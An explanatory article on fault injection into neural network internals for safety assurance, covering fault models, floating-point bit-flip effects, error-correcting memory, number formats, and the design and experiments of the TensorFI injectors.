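# Fault Injection into the Internals of Neural Networks for Safety Assurance

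## What fault injection does that ordinary testing does not

Fault injection tests a computer system by deliberately corrupting one part of it, usually while it runs, and recording how the rest behaves. In a neural network, engineers corrupt a number inside the computation, such as a stored parameter or the result of an intermediate step. *TreeFI* (2026), which proposes a way to use fewer injections, describes the practice as emulating faults during execution and observing their effect on the model's output. Safety ultimately depends on whether the car or aircraft that relies on the network then does something dangerous.

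Li, Hari and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, corrupted values inside image-recognition networks and found many cases in which a network no longer recognised a truck. In their example, a self-driving car's network labels the truck ahead as a bird, and the car may not brake in time. A single arithmetic error causes the mislabelling, even though the training and the camera image are sound.

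### How a network computes

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a long series of simple calculations. Its weights are numbers that training has settled and that the computer stores. Its operators are the individual computations, for example a matrix multiplication, or a convolution, which slides a small grid of weights across an image. The values that the operators produce along the way for one particular input are activations. A single artificial neuron with inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and an offset b computes

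a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

and passes the activation a to the next layer. The "max" step, which engineers call a ReLU, replaces any negative sum with zero. The numbers from the last layer are the output: a score for each category in an image classifier, or, in a language model, a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next.

A corrupted weight affects one input after another until it is reloaded, whereas a corrupted activation affects only the run in which it occurs. How often the hardware reuses a wrong value within a run also matters. Li and colleagues separated faults in a chip's arithmetic circuits, where the hardware reads a wrong value once, from faults in its small on-chip memories, where the hardware may read the same wrong value many times and spread it to many places.

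The damage depends largely on which bit flips. A common format stores each number in 32 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent, which sets the scale, and 23 for the digits. If a weight is 0.5, flipping the last digit bit changes it to about 0.50000006, a negligible change, but flipping the top exponent bit changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

### From fault to failure

Engineers who study dependable computing distinguish between faults, errors and failures, usually citing the definitions in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. In the driving example, a particle striking the chip is the fault, the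 wrong number it leaves behind is the error, and the network labelling the truck "bird" is the failure. For the car's planning software, that label is in turn an external fault. If the car then keeps its speed towards the truck, the whole system is in a hazard, a state that can lead to harm.

A fault often doesn't lead to a failure. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault dormant until it causes an error, and they stress that many errors never reach the outside of the system. Neural networks can cancel an error at many points. If a neuron's sum should be −3 and a fault makes it −500, the ReLU outputs zero either way. Max pooling keeps only the largest of several neighbouring activations, so an error in a smaller one has no effect unless it makes that value the largest. Engineers call an injected fault masked if it leaves the final output unchanged.

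To tell whether a fault changed the output, researchers compare the faulty run with a golden run, which is the same network on the same input with no fault. If the faulty run crashes or hangs, the operator at least knows that something is wrong. If it finishes normally but delivers a wrong output without any warning, the result is silent data corruption. According to a review of 139 papers cited in *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger* (2026), researchers have studied crashes and hangs too little compared with silent data corruption.

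"Wrong output" can be defined in several ways. In *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, Li, Hari and colleagues (2025) revisit their 2017 experiments, in which they injected 3,000 random faults into each hardware component, one fault per run. Their strictest criterion counted an output as corrupted if its top-ranked category differed from that of the fault-free run. A looser criterion required the new top category to fall outside the fault-free run's top five, and two others required the confidence score to shift by more than 10% or 20%.

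All of these compare the faulty run with the golden run, not with the correct label. If the undamaged network misclassifies the truck as a bird, a faulty run that also returns "bird" counts as masked. Fault injection therefore cannot replace accuracy testing.

### What a test set leaves out

Ordinary testing of a network varies its inputs. Developers run the network on examples held out from training and count the correct answers. They assume that the computer carries out every multiplication as the program specifies.

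We can write the network as a function f(x, e), where x is the input and e is any error inside the computation, with e = 0 for a clean run. Test accuracy is an average over many values of x, all at e = 0, while fault injection holds x fixed and varies e. However many inputs the developers test at e = 0, the results place no limit on what f does when e is not 0.

Accuracy figures cannot distinguish two networks that give the same answers but respond differently to a fault. Suppose that on some input a ReLU neuron's activation is 2 and its outgoing weight is 0.5, so it contributes 1 to the next layer. Multiplying the neuron's incoming weights and offset by 1,024 and dividing its outgoing weight by 1,024 raises the activation to 2,048 but leaves the contribution at 1. Because a ReLU only cuts off negative sums, the same cancellation works for every input, and the two networks give identical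 answers on any test set. If a fault then overwrites the activation with 100, the neuron's contribution jumps from 1 to 50 in the original network but drops from 1 to about 0.05 in the rescaled one.

In real hardware designs, Li and colleagues found that the choice of number format affected the rate of silent corruption more than the choice of network did. A 32-bit fixed-point format with 21 whole-number bits and 10 fraction bits had a silent corruption rate 260 times that of a format with 5 whole-number bits and 26 fraction bits, because a flipped bit in the wider range can change a value by much more. At its strictest level, ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, leads to a limit of 10 failures per billion hours for the chip that runs the network. As Li and colleagues pointed out in 2017, this limit applies regardless of the network's accuracy.

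Varying e requires access that input testing does not. In security research, a white-box attacker fully understands the deployed model, including its architecture, while a black-box attacker has only its inputs and its output labels or confidence scores (Yu, Tan and colleagues, *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems*, 2024). Fault injection is white-box in a stronger sense, because the tester must be able to write to the internals as well as read them. An attacker who studies the weights to design a misleading image still delivers the attack through the input, and the network processes that image without any arithmetic error. The tester must also know the system well enough to choose a sensible place to inject a fault. Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer, in *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools*, say that testers need to understand the system's architecture, structure and behaviour,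 including its existing detection and recovery mechanisms, before running an experiment.

### What "revealing an unsafe state" can mean

Suppose a tester flips a bit and a simulated car drives into a truck. Saying that fault injection "revealed an unsafe state" would be ambiguous, because the phrase could describe several findings that call for different repairs.

Fault injection can put a network into a state that it would reach only under a fault. If the activations in a layer never exceed 40 in normal use, no photograph will drive one to 10³⁸, but a flipped exponent bit can. Testing with more images would therefore never reveal the problem. Engineers have to make such faults rarer or catch the extreme value before it spreads.

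Fault injection may also reveal a broken protection. Li and colleagues describe a detector that records the normal range of activations in each layer, widens it by 10%, and raises an alarm at anything outside. On healthy hardware such a detector has almost nothing to detect, so ordinary tests can show that it seldom raises false alarms, but not whether it works when something is wrong. *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Arlat, Costes and colleagues, 1993) treats faults as the proper inputs of a fault-tolerance mechanism, which means that testing the mechanism requires supplying faults. According to the paper, injection can expose design mistakes in the protection, so that engineers can correct them, and can also yield an estimate of coverage, the proportion of faults that the protection handles properly.

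An injected fault may also expose a weakness that the system already had. Suppose a car's planning software acts on a single camera frame, and an injected error changes "truck" to "bird" for one frame, so the car fails to brake. Low sun or an unusual paint job might produce the same wrong label even when every circuit works correctly. Car makers have one standard, ISO 26262, for hazards caused by malfunctions and another, ISO/PAS 21448, for hazards that arise without a malfunction (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021, *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*). In this example the planner needs to be fixed, because more reliable chips would not change its reliance on a single frame.

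The distinction matters because an injected state may be one that no real fault produces. *TreeFI* assumes, as many studies do, that each fault flips a single bit, and explicitly leaves aside whether that is realistic. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) presents evidence that real hardware faults have more varied effects. It reports more than three million simulator hours of gate-level simulations of a production-class graphics processor. Some errors turned values into zero, infinity or "not a number", and most of those that flipped bits flipped more than one. This is a serious difficulty when only a fault can reach the injected state, because the state is dangerous only if some real fault produces it. But if ordinary operation can also produce a bad frame, a planner that trusts a single frame is poorly designed, however the tester produced the bad frame.

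### From circuit boards to neural networks

Fault injection is much older than its use on neural networks. In the 1970s engineers shorted connections on circuit boards to see what happened. A 1997 survey by Hsueh and colleagues described a range of hardware injectors. Messaline, built in Toulouse, forced false signals onto the pins of chips, and researchers used it on a computerised railway interlocking system. FIST, from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, put a two-processor computer in a vacuum chamber and exposed one processor to heavy-ion radiation while the other served as the reference, a golden run in hardware. Software injectors such as Ferrari, from the University of Texas, interrupted a running program and altered its registers or memory. They needed no expensive equipment, but they could not inject faults into parts of the machine that software cannot access. Hsueh and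 colleagues also gave a warning that still applies: injection is suitable only for studying emulated faults and does not by itself yield measures such as the mean time between failures.

Neural networks had a reputation for tolerating damage, though some researchers doubted it early on. *Fault tolerance of neural associative memories*, from 1989, examined Hopfield networks, an early design that stores patterns and recalls them, and concluded that neural structures are not by definition fault tolerant. Their tolerance depended strongly on the physical fault model and the stored information. In 2017, Li and colleagues still described their work as countering a general belief that deep networks largely tolerate soft errors, the transient faults that high-energy particles cause.

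Their later figures partly support that belief. In the studies of image and driving networks they compiled in 2025, the measured probability that a low-level transient error changes the output ranges from about 0.09% to 1.6%. Whether that probability is low enough depends on how often faults occur. If a chip had 10,000 bit flips per billion hours and 1% of them changed the output, it would fail 100 times in that period, ten times the automotive limit. In 2017, Li and colleagues projected that one accelerator design, Eyeriss, would exceed the limit by orders of magnitude without protection.

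Injectors for neural network frameworks came later, including PyTorchFI and TensorFI, and the literature grew quickly. *Resilience of Deep Learning applications*, a 2023 review that has since been extended, covers 220 articles from January 2019 to March 2024.

### Hardware faults and software bugs

Hardware faults, including particle strikes and defects in the silicon, can put a wrong value inside a network. Meta (2025) reports silent data corruption at a rate of about one fault per thousand devices in its large computing fleets, compared with a historical figure of one per million for bit flips from soft errors. It links the rise to denser circuits in AI accelerators. Errors from defective silicon can go unnoticed for a long time.

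Software bugs can corrupt a computation just as quietly. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how changes the AI company made in August 2025 caused such faults in the service behind its Claude language models. One performance optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so a user who asked a question in English might see a Thai word in the middle of the answer. Another change exposed a hidden bug in a compiler, the program that translates a network's operators into instructions for the chip. The bug affected the step that picks the most probable tokens, and according to InfoQ (2025) it disrupted requests to the Claude Haiku 3.5 model for almost two weeks. Anthropic attributed the problems to its infrastructure alone, so tests of the same models on correctly working infrastructure would not have shown them.

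Yu and colleagues sort existing injectors into those that mimic human mistakes and those that simulate hardware errors. Mutation testing, in which developers plant small mistakes in program code to see whether their tests catch them, belongs to the first group. In *TensorFI*, Chen, Narayanan and colleagues (2020) used one mechanism for both kinds of fault. They assumed that a fault inside an operator, whether a particle strike or a programming mistake causes it, corrupts only that operator's output, so a flipped bit or a random replacement value can represent either. This assumption makes testing far simpler, but it ignores that a compiler bug can recur every time the same conditions do, while a particle strike may never recur.

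## Choosing the fault model

A fault model specifies what an experiment corrupts, in what pattern, when, and for how long. Chen and colleagues, for example, used one flipped bit to represent either a particle strike or a programming mistake. Each part of the model should correspond to something that can go wrong in the machine or its software, because a failure rate measured under an impossible fault does not indicate the risk in service.

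Fault models differ considerably in how much detail they specify. *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ruospo, Pappalardo et al., 2025) describes a fault by four properties: the layer, the connection whose weight is faulty, the bit, and whether that bit is stuck at 0 or 1. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar et al., 2026) uses seven properties to describe a defective graphics processor (GPU) during the training of a language model: which GPU has the defect, which layer and which phase of the calculation it disturbs, when it appears, how often it acts, how many values it damages, and which bits it flips.

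### What to corrupt

Weights stay in memory for as long as the model runs, so a corrupted weight usually represents a memory error. Activations pass briefly through arithmetic circuits and registers (small stores inside the processor), so a corrupted activation represents an error in computation. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) follows this convention in its tests of language models. *Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models* (Gräfe, Sha and colleagues, 2023) points out that a wrong activation could come from the circuit that multiplies and adds, or from the register that holds the result before the next step. Attackers can also cause memory errors deliberately, and *Fault Injection for TensorFlow Applications* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues) represents these as corrupted weights and offsets.

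Narayanan and colleagues describe two injectors. TensorFI 1 corrupts the output of a single operator, while TensorFI 2 corrupts either the output of a whole layer or its stored weights. Working at an operator's output spares the tester from modelling what went wrong inside, but it can misrepresent how far the damage spreads. Take a matrix multiplication Y = AW, where A holds the activations, one row per token, and W holds the weights. Each element of the output is

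Yᵢⱼ = Aᵢ₁W₁ⱼ + Aᵢ₂W₂ⱼ + … + AᵢₙWₙⱼ

An error that adds δ to a finished sum changes one element of Y. An error that adds δ to the stored weight Wₖⱼ shifts every element in column j, by Aᵢₖδ in row i. An error that adds δ to the activation Aᵢₖ before the multiplication shifts every element in row i. An injector that changes a single element of Y therefore represents only the error in the finished sum.

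In language models, faults can also be injected into the key-value cache. As a model reads a prompt, it computes two sets of numbers for each token, called keys and values, and stores them in this cache in GPU memory so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. A flipped bit there persists like a corrupted weight, but only for as long as the model needs that piece of context. Huang, Di and Li had to extend their injector to reach the cache, because their first memory experiments corrupted only weights. Some services let several requests share the cached keys and values for text they have in common. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026) examines bit flips in such a shared block, where one error can affect many answers.

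During training, faults can also be injected into gradients, which determine how much each weight changes at each step. Tyagi and colleagues found that errors in weight gradients had little effect on the finished model, because training averages these gradients across GPUs and smooths them over successive steps. The effect was small even though these errors alter the weights directly, unlike errors in activations, which are discarded after use.

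### The pattern of the error

Most injectors offer some selection from the following patterns.

| Pattern | What the injector does | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| One flipped bit | Turns a 0 into a 1, or a 1 into a 0 | A particle strike on a memory cell or register |
| Several flipped bits | Inverts a group of bits, often neighbours | A failed wire or driver that many cells share |
| Stuck bit | Holds one bit at 0 or at 1 on every use | A manufacturing defect or wear |
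| Zero | Overwrites the value with 0 | A result that never arrives, or code that fails to write one |
| Random value | Overwrites the value with a random number | A bug or circuit fault whose exact effect is unknown |
| Added noise | Adds a small random amount | Lost precision in a circuit or in code |

*MRFI* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) separates faults that modify the original value, such as a bit flip or added noise, from faults that replace it, such as with a zero or a random number. For a random number, the tester has to choose a range, which largely determines how severe the test is. If a layer's activations normally lie between 0 and 40 and the injector draws from the same range, it will never produce an extreme value. If it draws all 32 bits at random, about 39% of the results will exceed a billion in magnitude or be infinite or NaN.

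Gräfe and colleagues, whose tool offers both random values and bit flips, recommend bit flips for simulating hardware faults realistically. Narayanan and colleagues compared bit flips with the other fault patterns in both of their tools and found that bit flips did more damage. A test that uses only zeros or modest random values may therefore make a network look safer than it is.

Memory faults often corrupt several bits at once. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon et al., 2026) lists the common cases. Two neighbouring bits can fail together when adjacent cells short-circuit. A fault in a local wordline, the wire that selects a row of cells, can corrupt up to 16 bits, and a worn-out driver circuit can corrupt up to 32. A 32-bit burst destroys one 32-bit weight or two neighbouring 16-bit weights. Single-weight fault models do not cover the second case.

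### When the fault strikes and how long it lasts

The timing of a fault matters most when later steps depend on earlier ones. A language model generates one token at a time and feeds each back in as input, so Huang, Di and Li let the tester inject a fault while the model processes the prompt, generates the first token of the answer, or generates any later token. Tyagi and colleagues started faults at three points in training and found that the earliest start gave the widest spread in final quality.

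A fault's duration depends on its cause. A particle strike causes a transient fault, which disturbs the circuit once. A permanent fault comes from a defect that the manufacturer's tests missed, a weak structure that breaks early in service, or ageing. Some permanent defects, which engineers call intermittent, produce a wrong result only with a particular voltage, temperature or pattern of data.

An error can outlast the fault that caused it. For example, a particle strike can leave a stored weight wrong until the network is next reloaded. Users of Gräfe and colleagues' tool must therefore choose whether a corrupted weight lasts for one image, a batch of images or the whole test set. If a car loads its network only at start-up and processes 30 camera frames a second, a weight corrupted just after start-up affects 108,000 frames in the next hour. A test that restores the weight after each image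 would miss any effect that builds up over successive frames.

A permanent defect stays in one place on the chip but does not always affect the same place in the network. The *MRFI* tool represents permanent errors by corrupting the same position every time. This suits a broken memory cell that always holds the same weight, but it suits a defective arithmetic unit in a GPU less well, because the GPU assigns that unit a different piece of the calculation each time. Tyagi and colleagues keep the faulty GPU and its error rate constant throughout a run and sample the affected layer and piece of the matrix again each time the defect acts.

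They modelled an intermittent defect with a single probability r, the chance that it corrupts something at each training step in which it could act. Values of r from 0.001 to 0.01 had no measurable effect on final model quality, but values of 0.05 and above reduced it. They also identified four ways a lasting defect can disrupt training. In their view, an experiment that injects one transient fault could reveal only the mildest of these, a brief spike in the training error followed by recovery.

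Many studies nevertheless leave out permanent faults. *ReaLM* (2025) excludes them as relatively straightforward to detect, but experience in large data centres makes this hard to accept. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) warns that too many defective chips pass manufacturing tests. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's training clusters and found that standard stress tests miss more than 60% of such devices. Testing before deployment caught only a quarter of the cases, while 40% emerged around a year later. When engineers repeated the calculation that had first triggered an alarm, some GPUs got it wrong every time and others about once in 100 million attempts.

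Software bugs do not fit neatly into either class. They are permanent in that the faulty code stays until someone changes it, but they may act only on certain inputs. The optimisation that made Claude produce stray Thai or Chinese characters affected one model from 25 August 2025 until Anthropic withdrew the optimisation on 2 September, but only some requests went wrong during that time. A fixed probability r can match how often such a bug acts, but not how its effect depends on the input.

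### Flipping a bit in a 32-bit number

The standard 32-bit floating-point format works like scientific notation in base two. Bit 31 is the sign s, bits 30 to 23 hold the exponent e as a whole number from 0 to 255, and bits 22 to 0 hold a fraction f between 0 and 1. For e from 1 to 254 the value is

x = (−1)ˢ × 2ᵉ⁻¹²⁷ × (1 + f)

The formula explains why the weight of 0.5 mentioned earlier jumps to about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Since 0.5 is 2⁻¹, its e is 126, or 01111110 in binary. The top exponent bit, bit 30, is worth 128, so flipping it from 0 to 1 raises e to 254 and the value to 2¹²⁷.

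The number 3.0 is 1.5 × 2¹, so e = 128, or 10000000 in binary. Bit 30 is already 1, so flipping it lowers e to 0. The format reserves that exponent for very small numbers, with the value 2⁻¹²⁶ × f. Since f is 0.5, the result is about 6 × 10⁻³⁹, which is effectively zero, whereas the same flip made the earlier number extremely large.

| Flipped bit | 0.5 becomes | 1.5 becomes | 3.0 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
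| 31 (sign) | −0.5 | −1.5 | −3.0 |
| 30 (top exponent bit) | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | "not a number" | 5.9 × 10⁻³⁹ |
| 29 (next exponent bit) | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ | 8.1 × 10⁻²⁰ | 5.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| 23 (lowest exponent bit) | 1.0 | 0.75 | 6.0 |
| 22 (top fraction bit) | 0.75 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 0 (lowest fraction bit) | 0.5 + 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.5 + 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.0 + 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |

Ko and colleagues give the general rule. With the exponent bits numbered from p = 0 (lowest) to p = 7 (highest), a flip from 0 to 1 multiplies the value by 2 raised to the power 2ᵖ, and a flip from 1 to 0 divides it by the same factor. For the top bit that factor is 2¹²⁸. Flips that shrink a value towards zero cause an error no larger than the value itself, and a single flip in the fraction changes a value by at most half, but exponent flips that enlarge a value can cause an effectively unlimited error. The rule does not hold when the new exponent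 is 0 or 255. The format reserves 255 for infinity and for "not a number", the result of an undefined calculation, which is why 1.5 has no ordinary value after a flip of bit 30.

Bit 30 is 0 in every number with a magnitude below 2, and trained weights are usually much smaller than that. A bit 30 stuck at 0 therefore doesn't change such a weight, but one stuck at 1 usually makes it enormous. A campaign that treats these two faults as interchangeable, or picks bits without regard to the values they belong to, will average harmless faults with disastrous ones.

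Experiments largely confirm this arithmetic. Ruospo and colleagues stuck individual weight bits at 0 or 1 in a digit classifier and an object detector, and all the unsafe outcomes came from exponent bits. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) corrupts the results of individual processor instructions in language models. Flips in bits 0 to 12 did almost no harm, and bits 30 and 31 were the most sensitive. Bit 31 is only the sign in a floating-point number, but it was probably sensitive partly because instructions also handle whole numbers and memory addresses, where it has a different meaning.

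### What error-correcting memory removes

Server GPUs store check bits alongside their data. In the design Ko and colleagues describe, the memory hardware computes 16 check bits for every block of 256 data bits when it writes the block. When it reads the block back, it recomputes the check bits and compares them with the stored ones. The comparison has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible results. One means that all the check bits match. Another 272 each identify a single flipped bit among the 256 data bits and 16 check bits, which the hardware can flip back. Most of the remaining results indicate an error that the hardware cannot correct.

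Engineers call this single-error correction, double-error detection. It always detects two flipped bits in a block. It can miss a larger error if the comparison happens to look like a match or a single flip. If the comparison result were random, this would happen about 273 times in 65,536, or 0.4% of the time. Ko and colleagues therefore put the detection rate for errors of more than two bits at about 99.6%.

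Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, followed a system with 1,168 NVIDIA GPUs for two and a half years. Its memory corrected single-bit errors so routinely that the logs did not record them. After a double-bit error, a GPU replaces the damaged row of memory with a spare one, and the A100 and H100 models can also stop any program that was using the bad address. These measures reduced the effect on running programs in 70.6% of cases. In one case the GPU failed to contain an error, which persisted for 17 days because nobody was monitoring the machine closely enough to reset it. NVIDIA's documentation describes similar features for handling memory errors in its newer Blackwell chips.

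Some memory corrects single-bit errors and detects double-bit errors. For a network stored in such memory, a test is unrealistic if it flips one or two bits of a weight and lets the network continue with the wrong value. The hardware would have repaired a single flipped bit, and two flipped bits would have raised an alarm and perhaps stopped the program. A stopped program can still create a hazard, for instance if a car loses its view of the road at speed, but the tester should simulate this as a loss of the network's output.

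Memory protection is far from complete, however. Meta's 54-day training run for its Llama 3 model, on 16,384 H100 GPUs, was interrupted 72 times by memory errors that the hardware could not correct, or once every 18 hours by Ko and colleagues' calculation. Earlier neutron-beam tests in *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM* pointed to a growing share of multi-bit errors, and the paper describes codes that handle them better. Most importantly, memory codes cannot detect a wrong result that the processor computes and then stores correctly. *Connecting the impact of silent data corruption with different training characteristics* notes that some hardware blocks have no protection against silent corruption. Zheng and colleagues traced the silent errors at ByteDance to defects in the processors' logic rather than memory, and found that units for complex mathematics failed more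 often than those for matrix multiplication.

Huang, Di and Li still inject single flips into weights because some GPUs and on-chip stores lack full protection, and because a single flip is the smallest disturbance from which to study how errors spread. Ruospo and colleagues add that correction circuits may cost too much for cheap embedded devices. Both arguments are reasonable, but the results then apply to unprotected memory. Huang, Di and Li also tried two flips in the same weight, and average accuracy across 13 tasks fell from 63.97% with one flip to 61.92% with two. A standard error-correcting code would detect such a double flip, so this result too is more relevant to unprotected memory.

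### Number formats

Few large networks now run entirely in 32-bit numbers. Half-precision float16 has 5 exponent bits and 10 fraction bits, while bfloat16 keeps the 8 exponent bits of the 32-bit format but has only 7 fraction bits. Newer formats use 8 bits or fewer, and many deployed networks store integers and a scale that converts them back to ordinary values. The table shows what happens to 0.5 when the most influential bit flips. For the 8-bit integer, it assumes a scale of 1/127, which covers weights from about −1 to 1.

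| Format | Exponent and fraction bits | Bit flipped | 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit float | 8 and 23 | Top exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| bfloat16 | 8 and 7 | Top exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| float16 | 5 and 10 | Top exponent bit | 32,768 |
| 8-bit float (E4M3) | 4 and 3 | Top exponent bit | 128 |
| 8-bit integer | None | Top bit | About −0.5 |

*From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) states more generally that the worst error grows exponentially with the number of bits in an integer, but doubly exponentially with the number of exponent bits in a floating-point number.

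When Huang, Di and Li tested how well language models recover from bit flips while answering questions, integer formats did best, followed by float16, the 32-bit format and bfloat16. They attribute bfloat16's last place to its large exponent field, but the 32-bit format has an exponent field of the same size. Part of the gap between these two formats probably comes from the experiment's design. Each run flips one random bit, which is the top exponent bit in 1 of 16 cases for bfloat16 but only 1 of 32 for the 32-bit format. If every bit in memory had the same small chance of flipping, a model with a given number of weights would have the same number of top-exponent-bit flips on average in either format.

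Tyagi and colleagues found a different order for training. They rank 8-bit floating point as the most resilient format, followed by bfloat16 and then float16, based on how little the quality of the finished models varied. This measure leaves out crashed runs, which produce no finished model. For the smaller of their two models, 41.9% of runs crashed in the 8-bit format, 26.9% in bfloat16 and 16.7% in float16. The shares of runs that finished with visibly changed quality were 0.5%, 6.3% and 11.0%, respectively. On these figures, the 8-bit format is the better choice for someone worried about silent damage, and float16 for someone who needs training to finish.

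*Golden Ruler* (2026) describes formats in which 32 neighbouring values share one 8-bit scale that consists only of an exponent. If the top bit of that scale flips, all 32 values grow or shrink by a factor of 2¹²⁸. An injector that corrupts only the individual values will never produce this error, so it needs to inject faults into the scale too.

A tester must also inject faults into values stored in the number format that the hardware uses. Developers often simulate an integer network in floating point, and flipping an exponent bit in the simulation creates a huge value that the integer hardware could not store. Huang, Liu and colleagues criticize many studies for not stating which format they assumed, which they say biases the results. Their tool converts each value to an integer, corrupts it and converts it back.

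### The usual simplifications

Most campaigns inject one fault per run, so each failure can be traced to its fault. Tyagi and colleagues also argue that two defects rarely act together at realistic rates. Testing single faults keeps the number of cases manageable, since a network with 10 million 16-bit weights has 160 million possible single-bit flips but about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ possible pairs. However, it excludes errors that build up in unprotected memory over time, and combinations such as a hardware fault that occurs while a safety check is already broken. Ruospo and colleagues doubt that testers can easily cover these cases, because nobody has a sound statistical basis for choosing among the practically endless combinations of faults, and an arbitrary choice can make the results too pessimistic or too optimistic.

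Studies that inject many faults usually give every bit the same independent chance of flipping. Ko and colleagues did this to measure how quickly accuracy collapses. At a rate of one flip per 10¹¹ bits, applied only to the top exponent bit, a small Llama model had about 1.5 flips per trial, and its accuracy fell close to random guessing in 10 of 100 trials. Assuming independent flips leaves out the 16-bit and 32-bit bursts described earlier, and any defect that damages a whole row of a matrix.

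Narayanan and colleagues also assume that the network's inputs are correct. This excludes a dirty lens or a failing camera, and therefore faults that strike when a poor image has already left the network close to a wrong answer. They further assume that the model's code contains no mistakes, so that the golden run can serve as the reference. A bug in the code would be present in the golden run too, so the comparison would not reveal it. Finally, they leave out training, arguing that it usually happens once and that developers can check the result. The slow drift that Tyagi and colleagues observed weakens that argument, since some of their damaged models had almost normal training curves but did worse on later tasks.

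Narayanan and colleagues also assume that a fault leaves the network's graph unchanged, so the same operators run in the same order and only the numbers differ. This assumption excludes a compiler that drops an operator, a processor that jumps to the wrong instruction, and errors in the integers that a program uses to organise its work. Zheng and colleagues encountered an error of the last kind at ByteDance, where a defective GPU corrupted the step that marks which tokens go to which part of a model. The program crashed a few lines later because two arrays no longer matched in size. The code at the crash site was correct, so the error message pointed the engineers to the wrong place.

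## Building the injector and checking it

An injector has to change a number in the middle of a network's computation. Engineers usually write networks in Python with a framework such as TensorFlow or PyTorch, which passes the heavy arithmetic to C++ or assembly routines tuned for each type of processor. A tester can't easily edit those routines, so injectors work around them. TensorFI 1 copies the whole computation, TensorFI 2 splits it at a layer, and PyTorchFI attaches a function that the framework calls whenever a layer runs.

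### Copying the graph

In the first version of TensorFlow, a program built a graph of its operators and their connections, and the graph could not be changed once it was complete. Narayanan and colleagues describe three simpler designs they rejected for TensorFI 1. They could not put a fault switch inside each operator, as some compiler-based injectors do, because the operators ran as compiled code. Rewriting the C++ code would have tied the tool to one TensorFlow version and one type of machine. Intercepting TensorFlow's high-level commands would have failed with libraries that manipulate the graph directly.

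TensorFI 1 instead builds a second graph beside the original. It creates a Python counterpart for every operator and connects the counterparts to the same constants and inputs. Values flow into the copy but never back out, so the original stays intact. Each time the program runs the network, TensorFI 1 executes either the original or the copy from start to finish. Every operator in the copy calculates its normal result, but the one chosen for injection corrupts that result before passing it on.

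Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a graph that adds two constants and multiplies the sum by an input. If the constants are 2 and 3 and the input is 4, the original graph returns 20. With a zero fault at the addition, the copy replaces the sum of 5 with 0 and returns 0, even though its multiplication works correctly.

The programmer changes one line of Python and describes the campaign in a configuration file. The faults can be zeros, random values or bit flips, and the last two can affect either one element of an operator's output or all of them. The file also sets whether to inject one fault in the entire run, one in a random instance of each type of operator, or one in each operator with a chosen probability.

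### The 2020 experiments

Chen and colleagues measured silent corruption in ten image classifiers and a steering model from the driving company comma.ai. They used 14 fault configurations and, for each program and configuration, made 1,000 random injections on each of 10 inputs. They counted a classifier's output as corrupted if the fault caused a misclassification. For the steering model, they counted deviations above thresholds of 15, 30, 60 and 120 degrees. The error bars were narrow, at most about 2.5 percentage points, but with only ten inputs they give little indication of how the rates would change with other images.

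Corruption rates differed widely between programs. A recurrent network, which carries information from one step of its calculation to the next, had a rate below 1% with a single bit flip per run and about 38% with a flip in each type of operator. The steering model did worse than the classifiers under single flips. An error can shift a steering angle directly, but a classifier's label stays correct as long as the right category still scores highest.

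Corruption rates also differed between operators within a single network. In a small convolutional network that read handwritten digits, faults in the ArgMax operator corrupted the result nearly 100% of the time. ArgMax picks the category with the highest score, so its output is the network's answer and no later operator can mask an error. Chen and colleagues therefore left it out of their other experiments, along with two more operators close to the output. Convolutions had fairly high corruption rates, while matrix multiplication (MatMul) and subtraction had low ones.

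MatMul's low corruption rate may be due to its position in the network. The network used MatMul only in its last two layers, and corruption rates fell steadily with depth: 31% in the first convolutional layer, 23% in the second, 14% in the next layer and 5% in the output layer. Chen and colleagues attribute the low rate to limited propagation, since errors spread and grow more in convolutions, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of the operator from the effect of its position. It gives no reason to expect MatMul to be equally safe in a network that uses it from the first layer onwards.

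Bit flips did more damage than random replacement values. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the random number generator, which usually produced values closer to the original than a bit flip did. With random values, the corruption rate of SqueezeNet, a compact image classifier, stayed low even when Chen and colleagues injected more faults.

They also used the tool to compare 36 versions of a simple network. Adding neurons to each layer reduced the corruption rate while accuracy stayed roughly constant, presumably because the extra neurons were redundant. Adding a third layer also reduced the rate, but adding a fourth raised it again, and the 2020 paper concluded that three layers were best. Narayanan and colleagues reported the same experiment in 2022, but this time they could not rule out that the pattern was a statistical anomaly.

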